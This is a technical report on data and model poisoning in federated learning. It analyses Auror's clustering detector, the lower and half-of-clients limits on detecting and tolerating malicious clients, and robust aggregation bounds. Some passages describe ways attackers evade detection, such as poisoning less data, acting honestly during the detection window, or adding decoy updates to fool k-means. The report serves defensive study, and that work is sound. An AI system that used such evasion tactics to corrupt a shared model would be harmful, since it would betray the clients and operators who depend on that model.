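# How many malicious participants feature-based poisoning defences can tolerate and detect

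## Poisoning, feature-based detection and the two limits

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many separate parties. Each participant, or client, such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. The raw data stay with the client, which helps privacy but prevents the server from inspecting them. A malicious client can send changes that damage the shared model, an attack researchers call poisoning. Crowdsourcing has the same problem, since some people who submit labels or ratings may lie.

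Feature-based defences try to identify poisoners from the values that clients contribute. If most clients send similar values and a few differ from them in a consistent way, the server treats those few as suspects. This fails once attackers make up half of the clients, because the server can no longer determine which group is honest. It also fails if attackers are very few or very cautious, because the server can't distinguish their values from the ordinary variation between honest clients.

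### One round of training

The term "federated learning" dates from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), by McMahan and colleagues. Training runs in rounds, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server selects some of the available clients.
2. These clients download the current model.
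3. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data, which changes the model's weights a little. The change is the client's update.
4. The server collects the updates and averages them.
5. The server adds the average to the model, and the next round starts from the result.

The average usually gives more weight to clients with more data. If client i holds dᵢ of the d training examples in the round and sends the update Δᵢ, then

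new model = old model + Σᵢ (dᵢ/d) Δᵢ.

When all clients hold the same number of examples, this is the plain mean. The formula does not limit how far a single large Δᵢ can move the model.

Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device from cross-silo learning. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or similar devices, and the server typically picks 50 to 5,000 of them per round from a population of at least a million. In cross-silo learning, the clients are 2 to 100 organisations, most of which take part in every round.

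Any defence that compares clients needs to see their individual updates. This is impossible in systems that use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) explicitly assumes that the server does not use secure aggregation.

In the crowdsourced case, a platform asks several people to tag the same photograph, rate the same film or mark the same email as spam or not. It combines their answers by a vote or an average and uses the results as ratings or training labels. Participants do no local training. *AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) gives two examples of poisoning in this setting: spammers who mark genuine emails as spam, and a company that bribes customers to rate its products highly.

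### Kinds of poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data but otherwise follows the protocol. The standard example is label flipping. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) had malicious clients relabel all their aeroplane pictures as birds and then train as instructed. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model and no access to the training software. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself and can send any numbers. Theorists call a client with this freedom "Byzantine".

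Avent and colleagues point out that data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, since altered data produce an altered update. A guarantee against arbitrary updates therefore also covers flipped labels. It is unclear how much of model poisoning an attacker could reproduce through data alone, so a defence's success in an experiment with flipped labels is little evidence that it would stop an attacker who designs updates directly.

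Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack is meant to worsen the model's overall performance or stop training from converging. A targeted attack is meant to cause one particular error, such as classifying green cars as birds, without changing the model's other behaviour. The usual measure of a targeted attack is the attack success rate, the percentage of targeted inputs that the trained model classifies as the attacker wants.

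Fung and colleagues show that poisoning can succeed with very few malicious clients. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using ten honest clients that each held the images of one digit. They then added malicious clients whose data were images of 1 labelled as 7. With one malicious client, the final model misclassified 35.9% of the test images of 1 as 7. With two, it misclassified 96.2%, while accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. The malicious clients were sybils, meaning multiple identities controlled by one attacker. Although the two sybils made up far less than half of the twelve clients, they outnumbered the one honest client that held images of 1.

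### Why poisoned data shift some features

A feature here is any number that the server can compute from a contribution, such as a gradient entry, a weight change, an internal activation or, in crowdsourcing, the answer itself. An update to a neural network contains one number per weight, and most of these numbers look the same whether or not the client has flipped labels. The numbers that differ are mainly in the last layer.

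A digit classifier has ten output neurons, one per digit, which together produce a probability for each digit. Let p be the probability that the model gives to "1" for some image, and let y be 1 if the image is labelled "1" and 0 otherwise. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, derive that for the usual training loss the gradient at the "1" neuron is p − y. Training moves against the gradient. For an image of a 1, an honest client's gradient is p − 1, which is negative, so its training raises the neuron's output. If a client has relabelled the image as 7, its gradient is p, which is positive, so its training lowers the output. The two gradients differ by exactly 1, whatever p is. At the "7" neuron they differ by 1 in the opposite direction, and at the other eight neurons they are identical.

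Jebreel and colleagues add that the gap persists as the model improves. Errors on the untouched digits shrink for every client, but honest and malicious clients keep training towards different labels for the flipped digit. They therefore examine only the gradients for the two affected neurons, since most of the full update is irrelevant to the attack.

Now average over all of a client's images. The gradient entry for the "1" neuron's bias (a constant that the neuron adds to its input) becomes the mean of p minus the share of images that carry the label "1". Suppose that the model is nearly untrained, so that p averages 0.10, and that about a tenth of every client's images show a 1. Honest clients then have values near 0.10 − 0.10 = 0. Clients that relabel every 1 as 7 have no images with the label "1" left, and their values lie near 0.10. Ten clients might send the following (the numbers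 are invented for illustration):

| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient entry | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Group | A | A | A | B | A | A | A | B | A | B |

The server runs the k-means algorithm, which here splits the values into two groups to minimise the total squared distance to the group centres. The centres are 0.00 and 0.10. If the server has decided beforehand that a distance above 0.06 between centres is too large to be chance, this entry is an indicative feature, meaning that its values split the clients into two clearly separated groups. Group B is smaller, so its members, clients 4, 8 and 10, are the suspects. A practical detector repeats this over many entries, because an honest client can land in the wrong group on one of them by chance.

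Real updates show such a split, at least under favourable conditions. Tolpegin and colleagues kept only the weight changes attached to the output neuron of the class under attack and reduced them to two dimensions. Malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster when 2%, 4%, 10% or 20% of the clients were malicious. The researchers tested only label flipping, with data spread evenly over the clients, and judged the separation from plots.

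### The two limits

Shen and colleagues put the range of such a detector into one line:

ε < f < n/2.

Here n is the number of clients, f is the number of malicious ones, and ε is the lower detection limit, below which the detector is unreliable. The value of ε depends on the data, so the server has to determine it for each dataset. The condition comes from the work on Auror, an early detector of this kind.

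Shen and colleagues introduce f as a "fraction" of the users and then compare it with n/2, which makes sense only if f is a count. Other papers use f, m or a percentage for either the count or the fraction. Below, f is the number of malicious clients and f/n is the malicious share. With 30 clients, the upper limit allows f = 14 but not f = 15, and f = 9 is a malicious share of 30%.

The upper limit exists because the detector can only compare clients with each other. If six of the ten clients in the table had flipped their labels, k-means would still find two groups, one near 0 and one near 0.10. But the four honest clients, near 0, would now be the smaller group, so the rule would flag them as malicious. With five clients in each group, neither is smaller. Better clustering would not help, because the clusters are already correct. The detector needs outside information about which group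 to trust, which a server with its own clean data may have. The formal proof of the half limit relies on the same symmetry between the groups.

The lower limit instead arises because honest clients also differ from each other. They hold different examples, and in each step they train on a small random batch. Fung and colleagues note that the smaller the batch, the more the updates scatter. Suppose the values of 100 honest clients for some entry are spread evenly from −0.05 to 0.05, and one malicious client is at 0.12. K-means then splits the honest clients in half, because isolating the malicious client would leave a total squared distance almost three times as large. The two centres lie about 0.05 apart, so the server discards the entry as uninformative and does not detect the attacker. With forty malicious clients at 0.12, the best split puts all forty in a group of their own, and the entry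 becomes indicative.

Detection depends on more than the number of attackers. In the ten-client table, a client that relabels just a fifth of its 1s would send about 0.02, the same as honest client 5. *GuardFed* (2025) explains more generally that natural divergence between gradients masks malicious behaviour, especially when the perturbations are small. So ε is best read as specific to a detector, the data and the attack, rather than as a number of clients alone.

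### IID and non-IID data

How much honest clients differ depends on how the data are spread among them. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples come from the same distribution, and non-IID when the distributions differ. With handwritten digits, each client in the IID case holds all ten digits in roughly equal numbers, while in the most extreme non-IID case each client holds only one digit. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018) uses both arrangements and an intermediate one with two digits per client. Real clients usually fall between the extremes, with most of the classes in different proportions.

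Non-IID data make training harder even when every client is honest. In one comparison by McMahan and colleagues, a small network needed 156 rounds to reach 97% accuracy on IID digit data and 1,100 rounds when each client held examples of only two digits.

For a detector, the consequences can be worse than a loss of speed. The experiment by Fung and colleagues had ten honest clients with one digit each and two sybils with 1s labelled as 7s. For a nearly untrained model, the earlier formula gives a bias entry for "1" of 0.10 − 1 = −0.90 for the honest client that holds the 1s and 0.10 for all the others, including the sybils. The outlier is honest, and it is the only client that could have corrected the attack. On the entry for "7", both sybils have −0.90, but so does the honest client that holds the real 7s. The simple rule that the smaller group is malicious therefore fails on both entries.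 Other entries may still separate the sybils from the honest clients, because the gradients of ordinary weights also depend on what the images look like.

Jebreel and colleagues warn that clustering defences that assume IID data, such as Auror, wrongly accuse many honest clients and miss many malicious ones when the data are non-IID. The literature review in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) still lists poorer performance under strongly non-IID data as a common weakness of defences.

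### Three questions that papers often merge

A defence can be said to work if it detects that there is an attack, if it identifies the attackers, or if the final model performs well despite the attack.

K-means returns two groups for any data, including data from ten honest clients, so finding two groups doesn't show that anyone is attacking. Some detectors therefore test for an attack first. According to *FedSECA* (2024), FLDetector predicts each client's update from past rounds, scores the client by the size of the error, and tests statistically whether the scores form more than one cluster. It splits the clients into two groups only if they do. In the experiments of *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), FLDetector's accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.96 under three different attacks with 10% malicious clients, but 0.65 when nobody was attacking. Every mistake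 without attackers is an honest client flagged as malicious, so FLDetector flagged about a third of the honest clients. Detectors are also likely to miss targeted attacks, because the model's overall accuracy may give no sign of a backdoor, as Avent and colleagues observe.

In this report, detection means identifying which clients are malicious. The detection rate is the percentage of malicious clients that a defence flags, and the false positive rate is the percentage of honest clients that it flags. In the ten-client table, a defence that flagged clients 4, 5 and 8 would have a detection rate of 67% (two of three) and a false positive rate of 14% (one of seven). Both rates are needed because a defence that flags every client has a detection rate of 100%.

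Tolerance means learning a good model despite the attackers, and it does not require identifying them. In robust aggregation, the server replaces the mean with a rule that extreme values cannot move far, such as the median. The mean of the ten entries in the table is 0.03, while the honest clients alone average 0.00. The median of all ten is 0.01, so it removes most of the attackers' influence. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020) distinguishes such methods, which absorb malicious updates, from methods that find and remove them. *FLAegis* (2025) combines the two by adding a detection step before an aggregation rule from the same team's earlier work, which weakened hostile updates without identifying their senders.

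The terminology does not always distinguish tolerating malicious participants from detecting them. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as the ability to remain unaffected by threats, or to recover from them, while performing reliably. A system could meet that definition without identifying any attacker, yet the survey also calls detecting and excluding adversaries vital to a reliable model.

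Too many attackers defeat both detection and tolerance, so the upper limit applies to both. The lower limit applies only to detection, because fewer attackers are easier for a median or a trimmed mean to tolerate.

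## The first test: the Auror experiments of 2016

The condition ε < f < n/2 comes from a small set of experiments that Shen and colleagues at the National University of Singapore presented at a computer security conference in December 2016. They used a system by Shokri and Shmatikov that was an early form of federated learning, though they did not call it that, in which clients add random noise to their gradients for privacy. As far as they knew, nobody had studied poisoning in deep learning systems, so they first measured the damage poisoners could do and then tested a defence, Auror, against the same attack.

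### The attack

All the experiments used 30 clients and two sets of images. For handwritten digits, each client held 2,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, and the model was a plain network with two hidden layers. For traffic signs, from the German GTSRB benchmark, each client held 1,300 images from 43 classes, and the model was a small convolutional network, a type designed for images. The digit model reached 86% accuracy and the traffic-sign model 84% when all clients were honest.

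In the main experiments, three, six or nine of the 30 clients were malicious (10%, 20% or 30%). Each malicious client kept only its images of one class (the source), copied them until they filled its quota, and labelled every copy as another class (the target). A client that attacked the digit 7 might compute its gradients on 2,000 pictures of a 7, all labelled 8. Malicious clients otherwise followed the protocol. They could collude and knew the learning algorithm, but they could not see the honest clients' data. On MNIST, Shen and colleagues tried every pair of source and target digits. On GTSRB they tried two pairs, labelling bicycle-crossing signs as wild-animal crossings and 20 km/h limits as 80 km/h.

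This attack is much cruder than ordinary label flipping, which mislabels only about a tenth of a digit client's images. The formula from the previous section (0.10 minus the share of images with the target label) gives honest clients a value near 0 for the bias of the target digit's neuron. A label flipper doubles its share of target labels from 10% to 20%, so its value is −0.10. A client whose images all carry the target label has a value of 0.10 − 1 = −0.90. These figures ignore the privacy noise, but they suggest that the first test of feature-based detection was fairly easy.

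The copying also makes the attack stronger. With three malicious clients on MNIST, the training data contain 6,000 mislabelled pictures of the source digit and roughly 27 × 200 = 5,400 correctly labelled ones. Without a defence, the three clients' attacks succeeded 65% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between pairs of digits. It was 3% for passing off a 4 as a 0 and 94% for a 0 as a 6. Nine malicious clients averaged 96% and reduced the model's overall accuracy by 24 percentage points. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images, so failing to recognise one digit at all would lower accuracy by only about 10 points. The attack must therefore have damaged the recognition of other digits too, which a careful targeted attacker would try to avoid.

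### How Auror selects clients for removal

The ten-client table in the previous section followed Auror's logic for a single feature. The full procedure repeats it for every number that the clients upload:

1. The server records each client's value for every feature over the first 10 epochs of training. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)
2. For each feature, k-means divides the clients into two clusters.
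3. If the centres of the two clusters are further apart than a threshold α, the feature is indicative. Shen and colleagues set α to 0.02 for MNIST and 0.0045 for GTSRB.
4. On each indicative feature, the members of any cluster with fewer than n/2 clients count as suspicious.
5. The server removes every client that is suspicious on more than 50% of the indicative features. This second threshold is called τ.
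6. The server trains the model again with the remaining clients.

Shen and colleagues do not say whether k-means treats a client's ten values for a feature as one point or clusters each epoch's values separately. They stop after ten epochs because honest and malicious gradients already differ enough by then, and because clustering every parameter takes a lot of computation. In *SoK*, a benchmark of 17 defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that Auror took 194 times as long per round as plain averaging, even on a small digit network.

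In return, the server does not need to know which class is under attack, unlike in Tolpegin and colleagues' defence, because Auror finds the relevant part of the network itself. When malicious clients labelled 7s as 8s, it identified 64 indicative features, and when they labelled 1s as 4s, it identified 67. All of them were in the last layer, as the gradient argument predicts. For comparison, Shen and colleagues plot one weight in the first hidden layer, for which the average gradients of the two clusters were indistinguishable.

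The threshold τ protects honest clients that occasionally land in the wrong cluster. In the test with 7s labelled as 8s and nine malicious clients, two honest clients were marked suspicious on 3 of the 64 indicative features. Auror would have removed them only if they had been marked suspicious on at least 33.

That margin was narrower with fewer attackers and fewer indicative features. The attack on speed-limit signs produced 55 indicative features in one experiment, apparently with nine malicious clients, but only 9 with three malicious clients. Two honest clients were suspicious on 2 of these 9, or 22%, compared with less than 5% in the digit example. The number of indicative features probably fell because k-means tends to split the honest clients instead when there are few attackers, which is also the reason for the lower limit.

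### Results with 10% to 30% malicious clients

Auror had a detection rate of 100% on both datasets when three, six or nine malicious clients poisoned all their data. The table shows how much this detection helped. The figures for digits are averages over the pairs of digits, and those for traffic signs come from the bicycle-crossing attack. Accuracy losses are in percentage points, compared with a model trained without attackers.

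| Malicious clients | Digits: attack success, no defence | Digits: accuracy loss, no defence | Digits: accuracy loss, Auror | Signs: attack success, no defence | Signs: attack success, Auror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (10%) | 65% | 9 | 0 | 31% | 1% |
| 6 (20%) | 91% | 16 | 1 | 18% | 2% |
| 9 (30%) | 96% | 24 | 3 | 79% | 2% |

The attack success rate on the digits also fell below 5% once Auror had removed the attackers. With nine malicious clients, the digit model still lost 3 points of accuracy, probably because the remaining 21 clients held only 42,000 of the 60,000 training images. The traffic-sign model lost no accuracy.

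Shen and colleagues report no false positive rates. The small drops in accuracy make it unlikely that Auror removed many honest clients, but the removal of one or two would be hard to notice. If losing nine clients' data lowers accuracy by 3 points, losing one more client's data lowers it very little.

Shen and colleagues also report no results for a run in which every client is honest, although their abstract claims that accuracy stays nearly unchanged without an attack. *FLAME* (2021), which introduces a later defence, objects that methods of this kind always treat the smaller of two clusters as malicious and so may remove many honest clients when nobody is attacking. The objection is too strong for Auror as Shen and colleagues describe it, because the server removes nobody if it finds no indicative feature. But this safeguard works only if α is larger than the chance distances between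 honest clients, which the experiments did not test directly.

The traffic-sign figures also vary considerably. Without a defence, attacks by six malicious clients were less successful than attacks by three. In a related test, with six malicious clients and 90% of their data poisoned, the attack success rate ranged from 1.6% to 57.8%. Shen and colleagues do not say how many runs they averaged, so small differences between two traffic-sign results mean little.

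### One malicious client among thirty

An attacker who wants to avoid detection can use fewer clients. Shen and colleagues tested the extreme case, a single malicious client with fully poisoned data. Auror detected this client 100% of the time on MNIST and 60% of the time on GTSRB, where the client labelled bicycle crossings as wild-animal crossings. A single client is either caught or missed in each run, so the 60% must be an average over several runs.

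These results roughly locate ε for this attack. On the digits it is below one client, so the experiments found no lower limit. On the signs, one attacker is too few for reliable detection and three are enough, but Shen and colleagues do not report a test with two.

They argue that the missed attacker did little harm, because the attack success rate was only 3% and accuracy fell by 1 point. It is unclear whether, in the runs where Auror caught the client, they measured this before or after removing it. The conclusion holds either way, because even if the 3% were an average that included runs where Auror removed the client, and the attack never worked in those runs, the average success rate in the 40% of runs where Auror missed it would be 3/0.4 = 7.5%.

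The single attacker did little damage even though its 1,300 mislabelled copies outnumbered the training images for an average class of traffic signs, which has about 900 across all clients. One plausible reason is that the server averages gradients over clients, which limits the weight of each client to a thirtieth. The distribution of the data also matters. The single malicious client in the experiment by Fung and colleagues did far more damage, but there only one honest client held images of the digit under attack. The 3% therefore applies to a setting in which many honest clients can correct the attack, and this one case is not enough to establish how the damage generally depends on the number of undetected attackers.

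### Partly poisoned data

The attacker can instead keep the same number of malicious clients but have each poison only part of its data. The remaining clean data makes each client's gradients more like those of honest clients. Shen and colleagues tested this with 5s labelled as 3s on MNIST. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the attack success rate.

| Malicious clients | 14% of their data poisoned | 18% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
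|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (10%) | 33% / 21% | 100% / 20% | 100% / 21% |
| 6 (20%) | **0% / 34%** | 100% / 38% | 100% / 45% |
| 9 (30%) | 74% / 54% | 100% / 69% | 100% / 68% |

They repeated the test on GTSRB with bicycle crossings labelled as wild-animal crossings, this time with larger poisoned shares:

| Malicious clients | 50% of their data poisoned | 70% poisoned | 90% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
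| 6 (20%) | 33% / 31% | 70% / 13% | 100% / 22% |
| 9 (30%) | 100% / 16% | 96% / 60% | 100% / 32% |

The attack success rate, the second number in each cell, is puzzling at first. With nine malicious clients and 20% poisoned data on MNIST, Auror detects every attacker, yet the attack succeeds 68% of the time. If the server had removed every attacker, only honest clients would have trained the model, and the success rate should have been below 5%, as in the main experiments, regardless of the number of attackers. But in the column for 20% poisoned data, where detection is always 100%, the success rate rises from 21% to 45% to 68% as the number of attackers grows.

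The figures make sense if Shen and colleagues measured attack success on a model trained with the malicious clients still included. The column would then show how strong each attack is without a defence, and the detection rate would show how often Auror could have stopped it. They do not say this in the paper, but it is the only reading that fits both sets of results.

On this reading, the 68% is not a failure of Auror, because a server that acted on the detections would have removed the attackers. The 34% in bold is a failure, because Auror detects none of the six malicious clients. The server therefore removes none of them, and the model misreads about one in three 5s as a 3.

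The damage is harder to estimate in the cells with partial detection. With nine malicious clients and 14% poisoned data, for example, the detection rate is 74%. If Auror caught all nine in 74% of runs and none in the rest, the attack would have its full 54% success rate in about a quarter of runs. If it caught about seven of the nine in every run, two would remain, and their success rate would probably be below the 21% that three such clients achieve undetected. The paper's averages do not distinguish between these cases.

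### The claim that evasion makes an attack harmless

Shen and colleagues conclude that attackers cannot evade Auror and still achieve their goal. In the abstract, they call this a strong guarantee that an evading attacker's effectiveness is "bounded". They offer no theorem for this, and their evidence is the single-attacker test and the two tables above. The tables support the claim only in part.

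Poisoning less data weakens the attack, but most of this loss occurs before the attacker begins to evade detection. Six malicious clients with fully poisoned data succeeded 91% of the time on average over all pairs of digits. In the attack on 5s, the success rate was already down to 45% with 20% poisoned data, and Auror still detected every malicious client. Reducing the poisoned data from 20% to 14% lowered the detection rate from 100% to 0%, while the success rate fell only 11 percentage points, to 34%. With three malicious clients, the same reduction lowered the detection rate from 100% to 33% and left the success rate at 21%.

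The traffic sign results provide even less support for the idea that evasion weakens the attack. When six clients poisoned half of their data, the success rate was 31%, and Auror detected a third of those clients. When the same number of clients poisoned all their data, the success rate without a defence was 18%. Evasion apparently made the attack stronger, but because results varied widely between runs, it is safer to conclude only that the experiment doesn't clearly show evasion weakening the attack.

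Shen and colleagues also point to the small loss of overall accuracy, which was 3 points for the undetected attack on 5s. But 5s make up about a tenth of the test images, so misreading a third of them lowers overall accuracy by about 3 points. Any attack on a single digit will have a small effect on overall accuracy, however well it works.

Whether 34% is harmless depends on the attacker's purpose. An attacker who wants every 5 misread has failed, but one in three may be enough for someone who can submit an input several times or who profits from each error. The experiments support a narrower claim than the one in the abstract, which is that completely undetected attackers did less damage than attackers who made no effort to hide.

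The tables also confirm that ε depends on the attack as well as the dataset. On MNIST, Auror always finds one client with fully poisoned data but never finds six clients with 14% poisoned data.

### How the choice of α decides what Auror finds

With six malicious clients on MNIST, the detection rate jumps from 0% to 100% when the poisoned share rises from 14% to 18%. A fixed threshold would produce such a jump. Less poison brings the centres of the two clusters closer together, and once their distance falls below α on every feature, no indicative features remain and Auror flags nobody. The malicious clients may still differ from the honest ones in a way that a lower threshold would expose, so the jump is better evidence of where Shen and colleagues set α than of what is detectable in the data.

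These results also raise doubts about whether Auror would detect ordinary label flipping, which the experiments did not cover. In the idealised calculation above, the bias of the target neuron is about −0.13 for a client with 14% poisoned data and about −0.16 for a client with 18%. Auror caught the clients with 18% but mostly missed those with 14% when attackers were few. A label flipper's value is −0.10, which is closer to the honest clients than either. The comparison is rough, because label flipping also shifts the neuron of the source digit and affects ordinary weights differently. Still, it suggests that Auror with α = 0.02 might miss an attack that later papers treat as standard.

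Shen and colleagues explain that α depends on the distribution of the training data, but they give no procedure for choosing α. The two values they use differ by a factor of more than four. A real server does not have the training data and does not know how many of its clients are honest. It could estimate normal distances from earlier rounds, but only if it had reason to believe that nobody had poisoned those rounds. If Shen and colleagues chose α after seeing how far apart honest and malicious gradients were, the 100% detection rates are partly a result of that choice.

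A very low α does not solve the problem, and its main drawback may be that Auror misses attackers. Suppose 64 features separate the malicious clients perfectly, and a low threshold admits another 500 that reflect only chance differences (the numbers are invented, apart from the 64). On a chance feature, a given client might be in the smaller cluster 40% of the time. A malicious client would then be suspicious on 64 + 200 = 264 of the 564 features, or 47%, and Auror would keep it, because τ requires more than 50%. An honest client would be suspicious on about 35%. Chance features therefore make attackers harder to detect, so α has to be low enough to include the features that separate them but high enough to exclude most of the chance ones.

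### Conditions outside the experiments

Auror's design assumes that fewer than n/2 clients are malicious, but the experiments tested at most nine attackers among 30 clients. Detection is likely to be harder with more attackers, because Auror treats the smaller cluster as suspicious and fewer misplaced honest clients would make it choose the wrong one. With nine attackers, seven honest clients would have to land in the attackers' cluster to make the honest cluster the smaller one. With 14 attackers, the most that the assumption allows, two would be enough, and the feature would then count against the remaining honest clients. Shen and colleagues did see two honest clients placed in the wrong cluster on the same number of features, though perhaps not on the same ones.

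They also divided the data without deliberately making it differ between clients. Jebreel and colleagues object that Auror does not suit non-IID data, and several other papers agree. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) argues that the defence would discard many clients with unusual data. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) argues that k-means could fail to identify the clusters, and *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) argues that Auror performs poorly on such data.

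Zhang and colleagues measured this when they retested Auror. They averaged the success rates of seven targeted attacks, most of them backdoors, which make the model misclassify inputs that contain a particular pattern. They used two training methods. Clients send an update after one local step in the first method and after several in the second. The table gives the results in that order.

| | Digits, IID | Digits, non-IID | Photographs, IID | Photographs, non-IID |
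|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 77.7%, 90.9% | 62.5%, 75.7% | 72.2%, 41.6% | 62.0%, 55.8% |
| Auror | 13.4%, 19.1% | 67.7%, 68.4% | 8.7%, 17.9% | 22.8%, 56.7% |

The IID columns show a large benefit from Auror, measured by an independent team against attacks that Shen and colleagues had not designed it to stop. On non-IID digits, Auror was hardly better than no defence. On non-IID photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, Auror with single-step updates still stopped most attacks, but the model's accuracy was only 44.3%, compared with 55.0% for plain averaging under the same attacks.

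Attackers in the 2016 experiments adapted to Auror only by using fewer clients or less poison. A malicious client that knew the procedure could behave honestly for the first ten epochs, so that Auror would find nothing to remove, and then start poisoning unless the server repeated the check. Attackers could also exploit Auror's use of k-means with exactly two clusters. *FLAME* illustrates this with two groups of malicious clients, one that plants a backdoor and another that sends random models as decoys. K-means then puts the backdoored models in the same cluster as the honest ones.

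Shen and colleagues also did not let malicious clients write their own updates. Zhang and colleagues tested Auror against eight such attacks, most of them meant to damage the model's overall performance. On IID digits, Auror raised average accuracy under attack from 71.2% to 85.6% with single-step updates, and from 75.1% to 88.2% with several local steps. On non-IID digits with single-step updates, it raised average accuracy only from 47.0% to 50.8%.

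## Why half is the upper limit, and how differences between clients lower it

No method that relies only on the clients' contributions can guarantee a good model once half of the clients are malicious. Auror's requirement that fewer than half be malicious comes mostly from this general limit, not from Auror's design or k-means. If the honest clients' data differ enough, the guarantee fails even when well under half of the clients are malicious.

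### Two scenarios that look the same to the server

In a simple example, ten clients train a model with a single parameter, θ. Five send updates that pull θ towards 0, and the other five send updates that pull it towards 10. In scenario I, the first five are honest, and the other five follow the protocol but use invented data for which the best value of θ is 10. In scenario II, the second five are honest and the first five have invented their data. The correct value of θ is 0 in scenario I and 10 in scenario II.

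The server receives the same messages in both scenarios, so it must produce the same model in both (or the same distribution of models, if it uses random numbers). The best compromise, θ = 5, is wrong by 5 in both scenarios, and any other value is wrong by more than 5 in one of them. If the attackers move their invented optimum from 10 to 1,000, the unavoidable error rises to 500. They can move it as far as they like, so no finite error bound holds in both scenarios.

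The argument also applies to larger shares of malicious clients. If seven of ten clients are malicious, three of the seven can imitate a consistent honest group while the other four send anything. The server again faces two equally plausible groups of three.

Detection fails for the same reason. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the second group and 10% of the first. In scenario I, its detection rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 10%. In scenario II, its detection rate is 10% and its false positive rate is 80%. A detector that beats random flagging in one scenario must do worse than random by the same margin in the other.

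All of this assumes that the server has no information apart from the messages: no clean data, no trusted client and no prior idea of what a plausible model looks like. Any of these could break the symmetry, and defences that tolerate more than half of clients being malicious usually rely on trusted data.

The argument also concerns guarantees, so it describes what attackers could achieve with the best possible strategy. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) assumes that attackers can see every other client's update, because methods that withstand such attackers also withstand weaker ones. A method that withstands weaker attackers may still fail against stronger ones. For example, if six of ten clients send random noise, the four honest clients may still stand out because they agree with each other.

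### Robust aggregation and its best possible accuracy

Below half, robust aggregation can limit the damage. How far the output of an aggregation rule F can end up from the honest clients' average depends on how much the honest clients vary. If they all send the same vector, any deviation is conspicuous, whereas a wide spread gives attackers room to hide. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, turned this into a definition. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors,

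‖F − m(S)‖² ≤ κ · V(S) for every group S of n − f clients.

Here m(S) is the mean of the vectors in S, and V(S) is their variance, the average squared distance from m(S). The squared error is at most κ (kappa), the rule's robustness coefficient, times the variance of the honest clients. The bound has to hold for every group of n − f clients because the server has no way to identify the honest one. The definition also treats f as known, whereas a real server has to use an assumed value and performs worse if that value is wrong.

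A lower κ is better, but there is a floor. Suppose that f = 3, that seven of ten clients send 0 and that three send 1. If the seven are honest, their variance is 0, so F must output exactly 0. But the honest clients might instead be the three that sent 1 and four of those that sent 0. Their mean is 3/7 and their variance is 12/49, so the output 0 has a squared error of 9/49. That is 0.75 times the variance, and no rule can have a κ below 0.75 for these values of n and f. The same calculation for general n and f gives

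κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

With 30 clients, the floor is 0.125 for three attackers, 0.75 for nine and 7 for fourteen. It grows without bound as the number of attackers approaches half the clients, so half is the upper limit here too.

Common rules differ in how close they come. The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values of each entry and averages the rest. According to *Fixing by Mixing*, its κ is proportional to f/n when attackers are few. The median, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors) and Krum (which selects the vector closest to its neighbours) do worse. Their κ stays of order 1 however few attackers there are, because they can differ from the honest average even when nobody is attacking.

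*Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest neighbour mixing (NNM) as a remedy. Before applying the aggregation rule, the server replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, itself included. In the first section's table of ten clients, with f = 3, the seven nearest neighbours of any honest value are the seven honest values, so every honest client's value becomes 0.00 and their scatter disappears. A malicious value near 0.10 becomes the average of three malicious and four honest values, or about 0.05, which is half-way towards the honest clients. In general, NNM reduces κ for all four rules to the order of f/n.

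The proven benefit is limited to small malicious shares. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that NNM improves a rule's κ if the malicious share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is less than 1/9 for any κ. Bucketing, an older technique in which the server first averages clients' updates in random groups, can lower a rule's breakdown point from 1/2 to 1/4 when the groups have two clients, because each attacker can spoil a different pair.

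No known rule reaches the floor exactly. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, studied MultiKrum, a popular variant of Krum that averages several of the vectors Krum ranks best. When MultiKrum averages n − f vectors and fewer than a third of the clients are malicious, its κ is at least four times the floor.

### How much honest gradients may differ

The definition covers a single round. Any theoretical result about the final model also requires a bound on the variance of the honest clients' gradients throughout training.

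Earlier work assumed that this variance never exceeds some constant, G². *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that the assumption fails even for least-squares regression, one of the simplest learning tasks. Its example has one parameter, θ, and two honest clients with one data point each. The first client's point has input 1 and output 0, so its loss is θ²/2 and its gradient is θ. The second client's point has input 0 and output 1, so its loss doesn't depend on θ and its gradient is always 0. The variance of the two gradients is θ²/4, which has no upper bound.

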